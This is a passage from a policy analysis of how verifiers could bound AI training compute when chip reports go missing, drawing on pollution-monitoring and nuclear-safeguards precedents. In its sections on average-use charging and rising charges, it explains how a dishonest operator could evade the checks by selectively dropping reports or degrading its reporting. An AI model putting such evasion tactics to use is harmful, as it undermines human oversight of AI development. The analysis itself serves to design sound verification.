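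If the operator can't provide this, the verifier could turn to the increasingly severe responses that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings. It could first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control treaties. It could then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, and next use methods it would normally avoid, such as reading the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters. A shutdown would stop the total from growing, but it wouldn't fill existing gaps in the reports.

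Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. This would be hard to justify after a single undetermined verdict, because the operator may have done nothing wrong. It makes more sense when the evidence against an operator repeatedly falls just short of proof.

The operator should normally pay to resolve the doubt, since it runs the machines and decides how much to spend on reliable reporting. Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, also puts the burden of proof on the operator. But the verifier should pay when its own equipment caused the gap.

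How to treat the run in the meantime depends on what crossing the threshold entails. In the EU it brings extra duties, so an operator could reasonably take on those duties until it can show that the run was smaller. Under a treaty that banned such runs, presuming that a run crossed the threshold could make an innocent operator lose its model or start a dispute between governments, so further investigation would be a better default.

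In one of Shavit's designs, a chip signs a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. A lost message therefore delays the operator's work immediately instead of leaving a gap in the verifier's evidence. However, a server outage could stop honest training everywhere.

Refusing to cooperate is different from being unable to. Shavit treats refusal to follow the verification steps as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation. But an operator that lets inspectors in and hands over a failed chip hasn't refused to cooperate, even if the chip can no longer produce a report.

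### Why average use is a tempting charge

The simplest way to avoid undetermined verdicts is to assume that chips worked at the same rate during the gaps as in the rest of the run. The total in the running example is then 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the verifier can clear the run.

If reports go missing at random, this estimate is very accurate. Suppose all the missing time came from 108 separate hours in which the whole cluster sent no reports, and utilisation typically varied by 20 percentage points from hour to hour. The typical error in the total would be about 2.3 × 10²², less than a tenth of the run's margin below the threshold.

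An operator who can choose which hours go unreported can defeat the method without altering the log. Running the chips at 64% of their 16-bit peak during those hours, or at 32% of their 8-bit peak, would be enough to push the true total past 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can reach around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so 64% is plausible.

Statistical tests on the timing of the gaps wouldn't help much, because an operator could use a random number generator to decide which reports to drop, and the gaps would look like accidents. The average is unsafe whenever the operator knows a period is going unreported and can change what the chips do in it.

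The same reasoning suggests that the average *is* safe when the verifier picks the hours and the operator can't tell which ones. Suppose the verifier secretly took trustworthy readings for 5,000 randomly chosen chip-hours out of the 21.6 million. With the same variation in utilisation, it could be 95% confident that the run's average was below 40.5% and its total below 9.83 × 10²⁴, even though most of the run was unmeasured.

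On a large cluster, even small gaps in the reports can amount to a lot of compute. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of their time over 100 days comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations at peak. That is equal to running every chip at peak for one day, and it is 86% of the European threshold. Counting the gaps at 40% of peak would include 3.5 × 10²⁴ of these operations and miss the other 5.2 × 10²⁴. The error is only 1.5% of a run that used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the missing chip time could have gone to a second, undeclared model.

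### The case against charging everything at peak

Counting gaps as if the chips ran at peak also has a serious fairness problem. The same training run can pass on one cluster and fail on another that breaks down more often, as the calculations with Meta's failure rates showed. An operator with older chips or fewer technicians would do worse, even if it was honest.

With trusted counters, operators give up a moderate share of the compute the rule allows. An operator that expects 5% of its chip-time to go missing can stay below an upper bound of 10²⁵ by stopping at 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, giving up 7%. With 10% missing, it would give up 13%. Without trusted counters, it would have to stop at 4 × 10²⁴ and give up 60%. Few operators would accept that, and they would have good reason to refuse.

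An upper bound is also not useful if it exceeds the threshold for almost every large run. Without counters, the bound for Llama 3 was above 10²⁶, although the run used only 3.8 × 10²⁵. If most honest runs were undetermined, the verifier would have to investigate all of them or get used to ignoring the result, and a cheater would benefit either way.

Baker and colleagues recognise a similar problem in compute accounting, where cautious assumptions about efficiency can leave honest operators unable to explain all their compute. They suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate. The verifier could also help the operator reach that level, though this would mean sharing technology with a possible rival.

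If both sides agreed that useful work could not exceed 60% of the 16-bit peak, the ceiling in the running example would fall to 9.95 × 10²⁴ and the run would pass. But that result would depend entirely on the 60% limit. If the operator reached 64%, or switched to 8-bit arithmetic, the run could cross the threshold unnoticed.

### Allowances and rising charges

A gap allowance is a compromise in which the verifier counts missing time at average use up to a set limit and at peak use beyond it. An allowance of 3% of chip-time would put the running example just under the threshold, at 9.996 × 10²⁴ operations. But if the chips ran at their 16-bit peak during the allowed gaps, up to 4.4 × 10²³ operations would go uncounted, so the verifier would have established only that the run was no larger than 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. An allowance in effect raises the threshold, and it is more honest to publish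 the higher threshold.

The allowance for missing reports should be a fixed number of operations, not a percentage, because 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster is nearly enough for a separate run at the European threshold. It should also cover all of an operator's runs over a long period. Otherwise, the operator could claim a new allowance for each run and use them all for the same hidden model.

US air pollution rules use a different compromise, in which the penalty for missing data increases as reporting gets worse. Large power plants continuously monitor the sulphur dioxide in their exhaust, but the monitors sometimes fail. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), specifies what the plant must report for each missing hour.

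| Hours with valid data | Short gaps | Longer gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90–95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80–90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
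| Below 80% | Highest value the plant could potentially produce | The same |

The plant may use a lower figure in the bottom two rows if it can demonstrate that its pollution controls were working during the gap. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it needs no substitute data if a backup monitor was running during the gap and had been certified before the gap began. Both provisions would suit compute. A verifier could assign a broken chip a lower compute figure based on a power meter it had already approved, but not on one installed after the chip failed.

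The next table applies the tiers to the running example. It assumes that all gaps are long and that the chips' recorded utilisation has a 90th percentile of 50%, a 95th percentile of 55% and a maximum of 60%. The last column gives the compute the rule would miss if the operator had run the chips at their 16-bit peak during the gaps.

| Chip-time with reports | Rate charged for gaps | Total under the rule | Worst-case total | Possible undercount |
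| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50% | 9.83 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| 93% | 55% | 9.96 × 10²⁴ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| 85% | 60% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 1.19 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 75% | 100% | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | 0 |

The rising charge gives an honest operator a good reason to fix its reporting, but it is an upper bound on the missing compute only in the last row. As reporting falls from 95% to 85%, the possible undercount grows because the extra missing time outweighs the higher rate. An operator far enough below the threshold to stay under it despite the higher charge could deliberately let its reporting slip to just over 80%.

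The comparison with power plants fails in at least two ways. A plant's recent emissions are a fair guide to its emissions in the missing hours because its fuel and boiler rarely change overnight, but a chip can switch jobs in minutes. The substitution rules also apply only while the plant is operating. It is hard to hide whether a plant is running, but the verifier often doesn't know whether a chip that has stopped reporting is still in use.

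Plants in the US acid rain programme need an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, so overestimating a plant's emissions by 1% raises its allowance costs by roughly 1%. With a compute threshold, a 1% overestimate can change the verdict if the training run's total is close to the threshold.

### Inspecting claimed failures

Operators will explain many gaps by claiming that a chip was broken. The verifier can't check every claim, but it can check a random sample, as it does when re-running declared work. By the same formula, if 5% of the claims are false, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 59 are true, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are false. The number of checks is the same for 1,000 claims or a million. As before, the verifier should weight its choices by chip-hours, so that the 5% refers to chip-hours rather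 than the number of claims.

Suppose the operator in the running example says that its chips were broken and idle for all 1.08 million missing hours. After 59 successful checks, the verifier could count 5% of those hours at peak and the rest as zero. The total would be 9.28 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Unlike the worst-case total, this is a statistical limit with a 5% chance of error.

The verdict itself would need far fewer checks. The run could exceed 10²⁵ only if the operator had used at least 64% of the missing hours at the 16-bit peak, and in that case three checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim. At the 8-bit peak the figures are 32% and eight checks. The 5% target matters more when a run is closer to the threshold or the gaps are larger.

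These calculations assume that an inspector always recognises a false claim. If inspectors recognise only half of them, the verifier needs 119 checks instead of 59. False claims are difficult to recognise after the event because a chip that is broken today may have been working last week, so the inspector ideally arrives while the chip's reports are still missing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has operators of nuclear fuel plants send frequent reports of their activities to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then visit at random, with little warning, to compare the reports with the plant. A data centre could report each broken chip in the same way, before it knew whether inspectors were coming. The IAEA also inspects several plants at almost the same time, to stop them from lending each other material that inspectors would then count twice. Inspecting data centres at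 almost the same time could likewise stop two of them from showing inspectors the same dead chip.

A single false claim shouldn't decide the verdict. If honest staff got 1% of their entries wrong, 59 checks would have a 45% chance of finding at least one mistake. The sensible response is to check more claims and, if errors keep appearing, to count the remaining ones at peak compute.

### Shavit's sampling formula

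Shavit uses the same logic in his search for hidden runs, in which inspectors check a random sample of chips for the snapshots of model weights that chips save at random times. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

where q = [H / (aTC)] × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. T is the length of the run in days, Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves each day. The fraction H / (aTC) is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could finish the run in time. The other factor in q is the chance that a chip used for the run has saved at least one snapshot.

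Suppose an operator owns 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a hidden run needs 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations over a year. The run would need at least 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have one after 30 days, so each inspection has about a 0.3% chance of catching the run. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its completion.

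Shavit assumes that the verifier knows how many chips the operator has, samples them at random, and can recognise both incriminating snapshots and signs of tampering. He also assumes that the hidden run uses its chips with perfect efficiency, which is cautious because a less efficient run would need more chips and so be easier to find. In his calculations, spreading the run over fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since the verifier has more monitoring periods in which to detect it.

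The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations, twice the threshold H. A snapshot from the first H operations can't be used to show a violation, because the operator could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. A run that ends just over H spends almost no time past the threshold, so the chips are unlikely to save a snapshot from that period. A run that reaches 2H performs another H operations past the threshold, and the formula gives the chance of catching a snapshot from that second half.

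The verifier could aim for half the threshold instead, which roughly doubles the inspections in this example, to 1,540 a year. But some of the snapshots it found would then come from legal runs that stopped between half the threshold and the full threshold, so it would have to investigate each one. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than twice the threshold may not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra compute.

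The formula cannot replace a bound in the running example. The dispute is about whether the run was 3% below the threshold or 4% above it, and sampling would probably miss a 4% excess. Sampling is better at finding a large run that the operator never declared.

If the verifier accepted without proof an operator's claim that a chip had died and lost its snapshots, the operator could hide the few chips that mattered. The verifier should therefore treat an unreadable chip as unresolved and inspect more of the chips that worked with it.

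### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with incomplete accounts for decades. They call the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

P_B is the amount of material at the start of the period, X the amount added, Y the amount removed, and P_E the amount measured at the end. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA distinguishes between separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material, such as powders and liquids. For items, MUF should be zero, and any other value needs investigating. For bulk material, the IAEA expects some discrepancy because no measurement is perfect.

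A cluster needs both standards. The verifier can count chips individually, so it has no reason to tolerate a missing one. Operations have to be measured in bulk, like a powder, so every operator would fail a standard that required a complete account of them.

Nuclear inspectors also struggle with bounds that are too wide. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, as its planning figure. It expects a typical measurement error of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its accounts. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year and closed its accounts annually, that error would be 80 kg, ten times the planning figure. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT argued that the IAEA couldn't meet its detection goals at large plants of this kind, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

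When a country's accounts fail to balance, the IAEA classes a significant difference as a possible anomaly rather than presuming guilt. It uses the same category when it can't meet a safeguards objective, "regardless of the reason". If the country's explanations are inadequate, it may carry out a special inspection with wider access. It also sends the country a formal statement of the amount unaccounted for and can add up these amounts over several periods. A compute verifier could likewise give the operator both bounds along with the verdict and keep a running total of uncharged or disputed chip-time.

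Errors in weighing plutonium can go in either direction and partly cancel out over time, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is sometimes negative, whereas missing chip-time never is. A dishonest operator can also choose what happens during the missing chip-time. A statistical margin that suits weighing errors would therefore be too generous for missing reports.

Plutonium also stays where it is unless somebody moves it, so when the IAEA doubts an account, it can have the plant measure everything again. Baker and colleagues describe this as a common but slow and costly response. Chip operations leave nothing to measure once they finish, so an inspector who found all 10,000 chips in their racks would learn nothing about what they had done the month before, unless their counters had kept running.
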